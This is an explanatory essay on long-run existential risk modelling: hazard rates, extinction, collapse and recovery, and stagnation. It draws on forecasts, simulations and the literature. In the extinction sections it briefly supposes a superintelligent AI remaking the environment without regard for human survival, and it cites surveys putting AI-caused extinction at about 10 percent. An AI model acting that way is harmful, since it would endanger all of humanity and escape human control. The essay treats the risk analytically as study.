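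The expected value of the future depends heavily on how soon the risk falls. If the risk were 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century afterwards, the expected value would be about 640v. If the dangerous period lasted twenty centuries, it would be about 15v. Even a risk of 0.1 percent per century is far too high for permanence, since it leaves only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a million years.

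Thorstad questions two explanations of how the risk could fall so far and stay low. He doubts that institutions founded today to prevent catastrophes would still exist, or have successors, in millions of years. He also finds that people who appeal to humanity's growing wisdom do not explain why greater wisdom would reduce risk quickly and substantially. Growth models in which risk rises and then falls offer a mechanism, but a comment on *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* points out that one such model assumes that safety research reduces risk exponentially, and fast enough, from the start.

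*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that a constant hazard is hard to believe. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. This implies a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, which seems reasonable, but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand years, which is far too low according to the paper.

One reason to reject a constant hazard rate is that dangers differ in kind. Asteroids and nuclear weapons pose what the reply calls state risks, which accumulate for as long as humanity is exposed to them. The invention of superintelligent AI may pose a transition risk, which humanity faces once and might then leave behind. A transition adds a fixed amount to the total hazard, while a constant state risk adds more every century without limit. Surviving superintelligence would therefore not be enough for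 permanence if a state risk persisted. Future inventions might also bring new transitions. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends Thorstad's framework to include several perilous periods separated by safer ones. If such periods kept coming and stayed about equally dangerous, the total hazard would still be infinite.

The reply also argues that we don't know the rate. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern Review's figure is at least ten times too high. Someone who gave equal weight to 0.1 and 0.01 percent a year should put the chance of surviving ten thousand years at about 18 percent. Applying the average of the two rates, 0.055 percent, would give only 0.4 percent. The correct figure is higher because almost all the civilizations that survived that long would have the low rate.

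This argument refutes confident predictions that civilization will end soon, but not the claim that it will end eventually. Suppose the hazard is constant but unknown, and our uncertainty about it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 percent per century. The chance of surviving t centuries is then 50/(50 + t), as in the middle column of the table above. We would become more optimistic the longer civilization survived, even though the actual hazard never changed. The chance of surviving forever would still be zero, because any constant hazard above zero eventually leads to extinction.

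We can give permanence a positive probability only if we believe that the total hazard might be finite. The reply suggests a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival, such as settlements on other worlds or a benevolent superintelligence with no rivals. A branching process, in which each settlement may found others before it dies, shows how settlements could ensure survival. When a reader asked why the figure should be 5 percent and not 0.5 or 50, the author answered that it was a subjective judgement. The reply therefore succeeds against anyone who is certain that the hazard will stay constant, but it does not supply the evidence that Thorstad finds missing.

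### Memory, changing rates and guessed numbers

The assumption that a system's future depends only on its current state, not its history, is harder to accept for collapsed civilizations than for disasters spreading through a network. In *Disaster Propagation Models*, Dohnal makes this assumption about networks and calls it "not general, but acceptable in most cases". *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* notes that a society that rebuilds after 500 years might face worse conditions than one that rebuilds after 10,000, when forests would have regrown and excess carbon dioxide would have left the air. A long industrial era would also leave fewer resources than a short one, but perhaps more knowledge.

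A modeller can restore some memory by adding states, as Arepo does by counting collapses. For example, the chain could have separate states for "collapsed for less than a thousand years" and "collapsed for longer". But each added state requires more probabilities, and nobody has observed a recovery from a global collapse.

Coarse states can also make security appear to strengthen with age when no civilization has become safer. Suppose half of all secure civilizations have a 1 percent chance per century of losing their security and the other half can never lose it. An observer who could not tell them apart would see the average hazard fall from 0.5 percent per century towards zero as the fragile ones dropped out. Observing that old regimes fall less often than new ones is therefore not enough to show that regimes entrench themselves over time.

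Hazard rates can also rise over time. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) considers a civilization in which a number of people or groups each have a small chance per year of using a technology that ends it. If that number stays constant, so does the hazard. A civilization that would have an even chance of lasting 600 years under a constant hazard has an even chance of lasting only about 190 years if the number grows by 1 percent a year. A simulation of collapse in scenarios developed by Haqq-Misra and colleagues includes resource depletion, so the danger depends on what a civilization has already used.

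If the rates are unknown, the number of civilizations so far is also evidence about them. Arepo observes that if humanity reached its hundredth civilization without going extinct or settling the stars, we should conclude that any single civilization is very unlikely to do either. A chain with fixed probabilities does not allow for this kind of learning. Arepo left it out because the models are meant to compare actions we could take now, using what we currently know.

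The most serious weakness is that the probabilities are mostly guesses. If the chances of becoming secure and of going extinct from perils in the worked chain could each be three times higher or lower than stated, the probability of ending secure could be anywhere from 13 to 89 percent.

Real estimates can differ by much more than that. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. They found two estimates of the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic that differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, although both came from the same simple model. They also found that researchers often keep citing estimates based on poor methods when better ones exist.

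Forecasts are a common substitute for data. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100 to infer how much the time of perils adds to the yearly risk of death. It then treats that increase as constant throughout the period. Forecasts for several dates give some information about timing, but none covers the centuries after 2100, and any claim about permanence depends on those centuries.

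Sepulveda-Jimenez tested how much the choice of model affects the estimated probability that civilization will suffer an unrecoverable collapse within a thousand years. The first of three models had a time of perils, the second was a continuous-time chain with competing risks, and in the third the hazard depended on how technological capability and governance developed together. All three used the same kinds of evidence, including forecasts of extinction by 2100 from a tournament of experts and skilled forecasters. For the natural background risk, they used a limit inferred from how long humans have already survived. This was the only rate the data could constrain tightly.

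The models' median estimates ranged from about 1 percent to about 49 percent, a gap larger than the uncertainty within any one model. The forecasts concerned extinction, whereas the models predicted unrecoverable collapse, so Sepulveda-Jimenez added a parameter for how closely the two were related. The forecasts contained almost no information about this parameter, so its final estimate was almost the same as the initial assumption.

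## Extinction

Extinction is the usual example of an absorbing state. According to Bostrom, "a comeback is impossible" afterwards. This claim is about biology and machinery, and whether it is correct depends on what has died out.

### Four meanings of extinction

"Extinction" can refer to the end of *Homo sapiens*, of all its descendants, of civilization on Earth, or of all intelligent life that originated on Earth. Bostrom cites an estimate that 99.9 percent of species that ever existed on Earth are extinct. The extinct species include the ancestors of *Homo sapiens*, although they have eight billion living descendants.

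If humans changed into another species, by evolution or by redesigning themselves, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct but would have living descendants. Bostrom points out that these descendants might die out later, so transformation may only postpone complete extinction. Machines that outlived their makers might or might not count as descendants.

Civilization on Earth could end while people survived, for example as foragers or in a settlement on Mars. Only the end of Earth-originating intelligence implies the other three outcomes.

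| What has ended | What might still exist | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | Descendants of another species | Machines restoring humans from stored genomes |
| All human descendants | Another intelligent species | Machines restoring humans from stored genomes |
| Civilization on Earth | Foragers, or settlers on other planets | Survivors rebuilding, settlers returning, or another species building its own |
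| Earth-originating intelligence | Simpler life | Another species evolving intelligence, or automatic machinery restoring humans |

In a note added to *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, Arepo asks whether "extinction" should mean only the end of human descendants, given that another species might evolve intelligence later. Arepo suggests that human survivors might regain their technology in a few thousand years, whereas lizards might take tens of millions of years to evolve advanced intelligence. Arepo would therefore assess a later species' prospects separately and add them to ours.

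### Whether intelligence could evolve again

Another species would have plenty of time. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) expect the brightening Sun to make Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years. Many estimates for complex life are closer to one billion years, but even that is almost twice the 540 million years since the Cambrian period began and animals diversified.

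A new intelligent species would also start with a great advantage, because the death of every human would still leave complex cells and many-celled organisms. In Bostrom's chronology, complex cells took about 1.8 billion years to evolve from simple ones, and many-celled organisms took another 1.4 billion. Apes, crows and octopuses, whose lineages separately evolved large brains or clever behaviour, might survive us. Our lineage took about two million years to go from its first human-like members to *Homo sapiens*.

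However, only one lineage in 540 million years of animal life has built an advanced technology. Animals in Australia and Madagascar have evolved largely in isolation for tens of millions of years, and no second such lineage arose in either place. A disaster that killed every human might also kill most other large-brained animals, although a disease that infected only humans would spare them.

We can infer little about how likely intelligence was to evolve from the fact that it evolved once. Any species that considers the question must belong to a lineage in which intelligence evolved, so it will find at least one success in its past even if success was extremely unlikely. If we took one success in 540 million years as a steady rate, the chance of another would be 84 percent within a billion years and 0.2 percent within a million. If the true rate were one per 100 billion years, the chance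 within a billion years would be about 1 percent, and we would still find one success in our past.

The date of that success is more informative. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that if evolution usually needed much less time than Earth provides, intelligence should have appeared early. It took about 4.5 billion years, and Earth has perhaps one billion habitable years left. We would expect intelligence to appear this late if it required several very unlikely steps. On the rare planets where *k* such steps all happen in time, they tend to be spread evenly over the habitable period, and the last happens on average a fraction k/(k + 1) of the way through. Humans appeared about 82 percent of the way through, which fits four or five steps.

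This calculation does not show which steps were hard. If the hard steps were all early ones, such as the origin of life and of complex cells, a new technological species might be likely to evolve. If one was the change from clever animals to a species that accumulates knowledge, that hard step would have to happen again. The end of Earth-originating intelligence would probably be absorbing over a million years, because evolution rarely produces so large a change that fast, but over a billion years it depends on which steps were hard.

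### Stored genomes and stranded survivors

In 2003, researchers in Spain cloned a bucardo, a kind of wild goat that had died out three years earlier. The kid lived for only a few minutes, during which the bucardo was no longer extinct. The researchers made the clone from frozen cells and used a living goat to carry the embryo. Machines trying to restore humans after extinction would need an artificial womb instead, and would then have to raise the children. Nobody has built such machines, though no known law of physics rules them out.

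If machinery that could restore humanity existed, "no living humans" would cover two states, one with working machinery and one without. Suppose that in each century the machinery has a 1 percent chance of restoring humanity and a 4 percent chance of failing for good. Humans would then have a 20 percent chance of returning. Extinction would become permanent only once the machinery had failed, which might be thousands of years after the last person died.

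Extinction can also become certain while people are still alive. If a disaster left only a few dozen survivors, on different continents and with no means of finding one another, humanity would continue for decades but could no longer avoid extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins allow that a catastrophe could cause extinction in this way, by killing virtually everyone and leaving the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

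The number of survivors is therefore a poor test of whether humanity is doomed. Organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. Yet 4,000 people living together, with numbers growing by 1 percent a year, would reach a million in about 550 years. A million infertile people would be far above the threshold but leave no descendants. Very small groups also face inbreeding and bad luck, such as a generation with few daughters, so there is no exact minimum size for a viable population.

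### Routes to extinction

A single event could kill everyone only if it made the whole planet lethal or its cause could reach survivors anywhere. Some scholars think a few human populations would survive the impact of an asteroid about ten kilometres across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago. Epidemics after European contact killed an estimated 90 percent of the Indigenous population of the Americas, yet many peoples survived. Disease contributed to only 3.7 percent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

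New technology might create more far-reaching causes of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a warning from biologists about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. Immune systems might fail to stop them and predators might be unable to eat them, so they could spread widely and infect humans, animals and plants. An artificial intelligence with superhuman planning ability might remake the environment without regard for human survival. Physicists have asked whether a particle collider could destroy Earth. Estimates of the risk of catastrophe from one American collider ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million, although cosmic rays often collide at much higher energies without catastrophe.

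A series of lesser disasters might cause extinction even if none of them would alone, but each would have to kill a very large share of the people left. Three successive disasters that each killed 99 percent of the people then alive would reduce eight billion people to 8,000. A series is more dangerous when earlier disasters make later ones worse. After a nuclear war, for example, survivors might be unable to contain a disease or deflect an asteroid. One team of modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, while another predicts less soot and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider total extinction very hard to bring about, even through several disasters combined.

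Humanity could also dwindle without a disaster if people had too few children for long enough. A population of eight billion that shrank by 1 percent a year would take about 1,400 years to fall below 5,000. The decline would have to affect every group throughout. If one community of a million people grew by 1 percent a year and its children kept its habits, it would outnumber the shrinking remainder of humanity in about 450 years. Chemicals that disrupt hormones could in principle lower fertility everywhere, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider it premature to call them an extinction threat.

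### The natural extinction rate

The natural rate of human extinction is hard to estimate because there are no past human extinctions to count, and any list of natural hazards might be incomplete. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead uses the time humanity has already survived, which is at least 200,000 years for *Homo sapiens*, and assumes a constant extinction rate. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the species would have had only a one in a million chance of surviving that long, so the natural rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been 1 in 10, so the rate is probably below that too. If the rate varied, these limits apply to its average.

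Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the probable upper limit to 1 in 870,000 a year. However, several species of *Homo* died out while the genus survived, so this figure limits the extinction rate of the whole genus and may be too low for a single species. Even at a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would have only about a 32 percent chance of lasting another million years.

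These calculations face the same difficulty as inferences about the evolution of intelligence, because only species that have survived can make them. If a species needs a long time to develop science, every species that dates its own fossils will find that it has a long history, however high its risk of extinction was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort the limits by modelling when a species becomes able to make such observations. If the chance of becoming able to do so is small and the same every year, the distortion is modest. Even if that chance is extremely small, the limit of 1 in 14,000 rises only to about 1 in 12,000, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

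The distortion is modest because a high extinction rate leaves little time to develop science. Suppose a species would last 1,000 years on average but would need a million years on average to develop science. The few species that succeeded would typically do so after about 1,000 years, whereas our species already has a history at least 200 times as long.

The objection succeeds if science cannot develop early. If it always took exactly 195,000 years, survival up to that point would not be evidence of safety, and we could learn only from the years since. The effect is similar if science requires a long sequence of steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject such models because they make it almost impossible for science to develop within 10,000 years. They add that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour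 became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is fairly weak evidence that science could have developed early, since making art is very different from dating fossils.

Other species provide a better check, because we could observe their extinctions no matter how likely our own was. The highest extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is about 1 in 560,000 per species per year. Human species and their close relatives typically lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years. These figures are all consistent with the limits based on 200,000 years of survival.

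The limits do not apply to risks that humans create, because our ancestors never faced them. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. Applying the same method to that period gives a probable limit of about 1 in 35 a year, which is so high that it rules out almost nothing. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If Kennedy was right and one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was more than four times the limit of 1 in 14,000 a year.

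Human activity can also make natural hazards worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite Baum's warning that the natural limit does not account for how such hazards might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization. Air travel, for example, could spread a disease that would once have stayed local. The limit still helps in assessing such claims, because anyone who puts the risk of extinction from natural disease at 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have raised it at least 14-fold.

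### Current estimates

Estimates that include human-made risks rely mostly on judgement. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022. The participants were specialists in the relevant risks and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median specialist gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. Spread evenly over 78 years, these are about 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 7,800 a year, both higher than the limit of 1 in 14,000 for natural risks.

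Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. The choice of participants may explain some of the gap. About 42 percent of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and concern about extinction is common in that movement. The wording of the questions may matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, but nobody had tested this.

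ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also report a 2008 survey in which experts on global catastrophes put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent. They cite a more recent survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six for the next century covers every existential catastrophe, including those with survivors, so it is not directly comparable.

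Newer forecasts often concern disasters smaller than extinction. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in May and June about catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. If AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert expects a 15 percent chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Most such catastrophes would presumably leave billions of survivors, so the chance of extinction should be much lower.

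In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear war and malicious use of AI as the only two of 17 global threats that could cause human extinction this century, according to *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams). An accompanying editorial called both unlikely. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026).

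The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such figures come from no validated model or method, and that governments should not base policy on them. This is a good reason to distrust the exact numbers, but a weaker reason to doubt that human-made risks exceed natural ones. Even if the superforecasters' estimate is ten times too high, the corrected figure would still be above 1 in 87,000 a year, the probable upper limit on natural risk.

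## Collapse and whether recovery could fail for good

A catastrophe that killed most people would probably leave survivors, whose descendants might rebuild an advanced society. If they never did, humanity could continue for a very long time with little technology. They might also rebuild repeatedly but lose what they had built each time.

### What counts as a collapse

Writers disagree about what a society must lose to count as collapsed. According to the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, whose definition appears in Roman's *Theories and Models*, a society collapses when it quickly loses much of its social and political complexity. Rodriguez, who studied whether the survivors of a global disaster would die out, defines collapse as the failure of nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, electricity, transport and effective government, at the same time for more than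 six months. A Happier World, a video series based on the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, defines it as losing the ability to make most industrial technology. The fall of the Western Roman Empire meets only Tainter's definition.

None of these definitions implies that collapse is permanent. If the world lost its critical systems for a year and then restored them, it would have collapsed by Rodriguez's definition and then recovered. Whether a society has recovered also depends on what it must regain. If the descendants of foragers regained the technology of 1750, they would have recovered farming but not industry. For a claim about end states, the natural standard for recovery is an industrial society, since people without industry cannot reach any of the more advanced conditions.

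After an irreversible collapse, the survivors' descendants could still die out, so the collapse would not strictly be an absorbing state. The permanent condition would be a closed set containing "collapsed" and "extinct". An endless cycle of collapse and recovery would be a different closed set because it would also contain advanced societies, in which people might spend most of their history.

### Why one successful group might be enough

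Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humans would survive but could never rebuild from. This argument depends on how thoroughly people have searched for examples, but Rodriguez's work on survival suggests why examples are scarce.

Suppose a disaster leaves eight million people in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. Rodriguez calculates that if the groups' fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is only about 1 in 3,000. She does not consider whether the survivors would regain their technology, but the same arithmetic applies to rebuilding, since one group that industrialized could spread its methods to the others.

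Rodriguez also expects survivors to have some time to learn, because they could live on leftover food and goods for one to ten years. She calls this the grace period, following Lewis Dartnell, author of *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilization. One to two billion people are subsistence farmers and already know how to grow their own food. Training and equipment alone might not be enough, however. The more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting techniques of the local Inuit. Rodriguez thinks extinction would become more likely than not only if the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

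The calculation assumes that the groups fail independently, so it is less reassuring about rebuilding than about survival. A drought might destroy one group and spare the rest, but a worldwide shortage of accessible coal would affect them all. If industry required something that no longer existed anywhere, having 800 groups instead of one would not make rebuilding more likely.

### What regional collapses can show

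Past societies often recovered from severe losses. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and the population returned to its earlier level about two centuries later. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bombing. The city of Rome took about 1,400 years to exceed its ancient peak population, which it did in the 1930s.

All these disasters left other advanced societies intact. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and while Rome was a small town, Constantinople, Baghdad and several Chinese cities flourished. Bostrom notes that every historical collapse has been local, and according to A Happier World none has killed more than 20 percent of the world's population. So there is no historical example of recovery after every advanced society had collapsed.

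Prehistory offers some evidence about recovery without advanced neighbours. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, describes a study that used radiocarbon dates to trace population declines over the past 30,000 years. Most populations recovered within 100 to 500 years, and the longest decline lasted 2,000 years. Populations with frequent declines tended to recover faster, so Jehn suspects that modern civilization might recover slowly because it has little experience of recovering.

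Jehn estimates that moving from foraging to established farming would take about 2,000 years, reaching a complex preindustrial society another 2,500, and industrializing another 500, for a total of about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn assumes favourable conditions throughout and combines typical times from different places, since no single society went through all the stages at these speeds. China cut the share of its workers in agriculture from about 80 to 25 percent in 50 years, but it could borrow methods from countries that had already industrialized.

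The last stage is the hardest to assess because the Industrial Revolution happened only once, in Britain. The lack of other cases is only weak evidence that industrialization is rare, since British methods spread before anyone else had much time to develop their own. We also have only weak evidence that industrialization is likely, because only people living after an industrial revolution would ask why it happened.

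A society with even a low chance of industrializing would probably do so eventually. Suppose that a farming society has only a 10 percent chance of industrializing in any 10,000-year period, which is about how long ago farming began. The chance that it would not industrialize within a million years is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Extinction would be a greater danger. At a natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, there would be about a 10 percent chance that people would die out before industrializing.

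By the 1 percent standard, the failure to industrialize would be absorbing over a million years only if the chance of industrializing were below about 1 in 10,000 in each 10,000-year period. Anyone who believes in permanent collapse therefore needs a reason to think recovery would be almost impossible, because a merely difficult recovery would eventually happen.

### Fuel, minerals, knowledge and climate

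The most commonly cited obstacle to recovery is a shortage of accessible coal. Industrial societies have already burned much of the easily reached coal, and A Happier World argues that 80 million survivors without it would find it extremely hard to industrialize. A reader of Jehn's essay argues that Britain industrialized because it could exploit vast coal deposits, and that a society without such fuel would probably never recover. The same reader says industrial food production uses about 13 calories of fossil energy per calorie of food. Another reader replies that some coal is still easy to reach.

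Survivors would have substitutes for fossil fuels. Charcoal burns hotter than coal, and the trees regrow, but they need land that could otherwise grow food. A traditional windmill fitted with a generator can produce more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, while an average American's way of life takes about 90,000. Energy might therefore be so expensive that output grew no faster than population. Each improvement would then feed more people without making anyone richer. Such a trap could last for many generations, but to be permanent it would have to hold in every region, including any where people limited the size of their families or had good sites for water power.

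Metals are less of a problem than fuel because mining and use do not destroy them. As Jehn points out, survivors could melt down already refined metal. Phosphorus, an essential ingredient of fertilizer, is harder to recover because rain washes much of it from fields into lakes and seas. Farmers can recycle some by using manure and crushed bones, as they did long before large-scale phosphate mining. A shortage would therefore limit how many people the land could feed, but it would not end farming.

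Knowledge can disappear even when things made with it survive. European builders lost the Roman method of making concrete for more than a thousand years, although the Pantheon was still standing. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers, and a small group has few exceptional pupils to make up for this. Libraries would help, although books teach facts better than manual skills. But even a total loss of knowledge would only return people to the position of their ancestors, who developed farming and metalworking without books. Lost knowledge could delay recovery for thousands of years, but it could make collapse permanent only if something else had also changed.

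Warming might be such a change. Farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that it needs a warm and stable climate. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* cites an assessment of 16 tipping elements, parts of the climate system that keep changing by themselves once warming passes a threshold. Six are likely to tip at 1.5 to 2°C of warming, including the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica. Losing these ice sheets would flood coasts but would not by itself prevent farming inland. More extreme warming might prevent it, and temperatures could take hundreds of thousands of years to return to today's level.

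A good climate may not be enough either. *Homo sapiens* lived through the previous warm period, about 125,000 years ago, without taking up farming, as far as archaeologists know. Jehn thinks the long delay before farming began is a reason to doubt that foragers would quickly return to it, unless climate was the main cause of the delay. Survivors who kept their seeds and farming skills would avoid this difficulty, so a collapse that stopped at preindustrial farming would be much easier to reverse.

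Soil can form again within thousands of years and the climate can recover within a million years, but burnt coal and scattered phosphorus would not return in that time. The case for a permanent collapse therefore depends mainly on whether people can build an industrial society without them, which nobody has tried.

Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection of studies of past societies, thinks unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but says nobody can rule it out. Commenting on a summary of a video by A Happier World, he argued that it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. A temporary collapse could therefore have a permanent effect, for example if the first society to recover were a dictatorship that nobody could later remove.

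### Whether collapse could repeat forever

Bostrom argues that few causes of collapse could produce an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. The cause would have to affect every advanced society, because otherwise one that it did not affect would eventually arise. It would also have to leave advanced societies no realistic chance of overcoming it, because otherwise one would eventually do so. Yet it could not kill everyone. An endless cycle would therefore need a carefully balanced mechanism that kept development within a narrow range.

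A cycle of collapse and recovery would be likely to last a million years only if the chance of leaving it in each round were very small. If each round took 5,000 years, a million years would contain 200 rounds. With a 1 percent chance in each round that people would either die out or build a society that lasted, the cycle would have only a 13 percent chance of continuing for the whole period. To count as absorbing by the 1 percent standard, the cycle would need the chance of leaving it to stay below about 1 in 20,000 per round.

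The leading explanations of past collapses do not seem to describe such a mechanism. Tainter argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, such as by adding officials, armies and colonies, until each addition costs more than it is worth. A society that cannot then scale back eventually collapses. This implies that a society that can scale back might survive. The geographer Jared Diamond emphasises environmental damage, including deforestation and overhunting, which people can learn to prevent.

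Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, argues that inequality makes societies fragile and democratic participation makes them more resilient, according to *The people's history of collapse*, a discussion of his book *Goliath's Curse*. If Kemp is right, a society that stayed equal and democratic might escape the cycle of collapse and recovery. Inequality could keep the cycle going forever only if every society that grew rich became dangerously unequal again, no matter how often people had seen the result.

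A cycle might also end because each collapse made the next recovery harder, as in Arepo's decay model. Suppose the chance of failing to recover is 1 percent after the first collapse and doubles after each later one. The chance of recovering from all of the first six collapses is about 49 percent, and from all of the first seven about 18 percent. This partly answers Bostrom's argument about single collapses, because a series of collapses could leave humanity unable to rebuild even if it would almost certainly recover from the first.

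### A simulation of collapse and recovery

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated collapse and recovery over 1,000 years in the ten scenarios for Earth's future that Haqq-Misra and colleagues had developed earlier. In each simulated year, a civilization has a level of technology T and a stock of resources R. While it is active, these change as follows:

T(t + 1) = T(t) + r

R(t + 1) = R(t) − δ

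Each year, technology grows by a fixed amount r and the civilization uses a fixed amount δ of its resources. It collapses when the resources run out or after a random disaster, which has a fixed probability h of striking each year. A collapse reduces technology to a fraction c of its previous level and resources to zero. The civilization then lies dormant for d years, after which its resources return to a fraction f of the original amount and technology starts growing again.

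In the scenario called Living with the Land, a civilization starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so the stock lasts 240 years. The civilization then lies dormant for 100 years, recovers a tenth of its original stock, and uses up those 60 units in 24 years. It completes six of these 124-year cycles before year 1,000, so it is active for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years, or 38.4 percent of the first 1,000 years.

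Blanco and colleagues ran each scenario 200 times with small random changes to most of the values. The table gives results for seven of the ten.

| Scenario | Initial resources | Used per year | Chance of random disaster per year | Average share of time active | Average number of collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 0 | 38% | 6.6 |
| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 57% | 7.5 |
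| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 0 | 87% | about 2 |
| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 0 | 91% | 1.5 |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 0.05% | 99% | none in about two-thirds of runs |
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Out of Eden | 2,700 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The two most influential values were the fraction of resources that returns after a collapse (f) and the rate at which the civilization uses them (δ), except in the high-risk Sword of Damocles scenario, where random disasters mattered most. These two values generally matter most because, without random disasters, each active period after the first lasts fR₀/δ years, where R₀ is the original stock. Doubling f therefore has the same effect on these periods as halving δ. Blanco and colleagues suggest that seed banks and stores of essential knowledge could raise the fraction that survives. They add that people would recover faster if they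 could understand their predecessors' records.

Living with the Land looks more active over 1,000 years than it would over a longer period. The initial 240 active years never recur, so the active share eventually falls to 24 years in every 124, or about 19 percent. Technology also declines from its starting level of 1. Each collapse destroys four-fifths of it, and from the third recovery onwards it stays below 0.2. The civilization still counts as active because activity in the model depends only on having some resources left.

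In the simulation by Blanco and colleagues, the amount of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect on how much of the time a civilization is active, because technology cannot reduce the use of resources, open up new ones or shorten recovery. The simulation therefore cannot test whether lost knowledge would prevent rebuilding, and Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks any feedback between technology and resources.

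Blanco and colleagues based the values for resources, disasters and recovery on the scenarios' stories. They say the recovery values are "not based on empirical observation", and the same is true of the others. Surprisingly, Living with the Land, which they describe as a low-impact society, uses resources faster than any other scenario. Golden Age and Out of Eden never collapse because they use no resources and face no random disasters. Blanco and colleagues conclude that a civilization's fate depends less on luck than on design, but in these two scenarios they had ruled out collapse before running the simulation.

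The simulation also makes endless cycling look easier than Bostrom's argument implies. Blanco and colleagues mention occasional extinction in the Transhumanism scenario, but the equations contain no extinct state, and every dormant civilization recovers after a set delay. The same fraction of resources returns after every collapse, so prospects never worsen with repeated collapses. A civilization that exhausts its resources also cannot learn to use them sustainably. In scenarios that run out of resources, the cycle continues without any careful balance because the equations allow neither extinction nor escape from the cycle.

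## Permanent stagnation

A civilization could survive for a very long time without developing much beyond some level of technology. People might still write music, change governments and fight wars, but each generation would have roughly the same tools as the last. This counts as stagnation only if that level is well below what physics allows. A civilization that stopped inventing because it already had every useful technology would not be stagnant in this sense.

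Development might stop because people cannot go further, choose not to, or are too few to find new ideas. A limit set by the laws of physics would be permanent, but people can reverse a choice, and a shrinking population can start to grow again.

### Inability and choice

Bostrom doubts that technology has just reached its final level, since the past six generations have seen the fastest change in recorded history. If the world economy kept growing at the rate of the half century before he wrote, the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100. Development might instead continue for a while and then level off before reaching the posthuman condition. Bostrom considers three explanations for such a plateau and finds problems with all of them.

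One argument for permanent stagnation is that a posthuman condition is physically impossible. Bostrom replies that the laws of physics appear to permit it, and that better medicine alone could achieve it. He counts a life expectancy of 500 years as posthuman, and someone who kept the yearly risk of death of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average.

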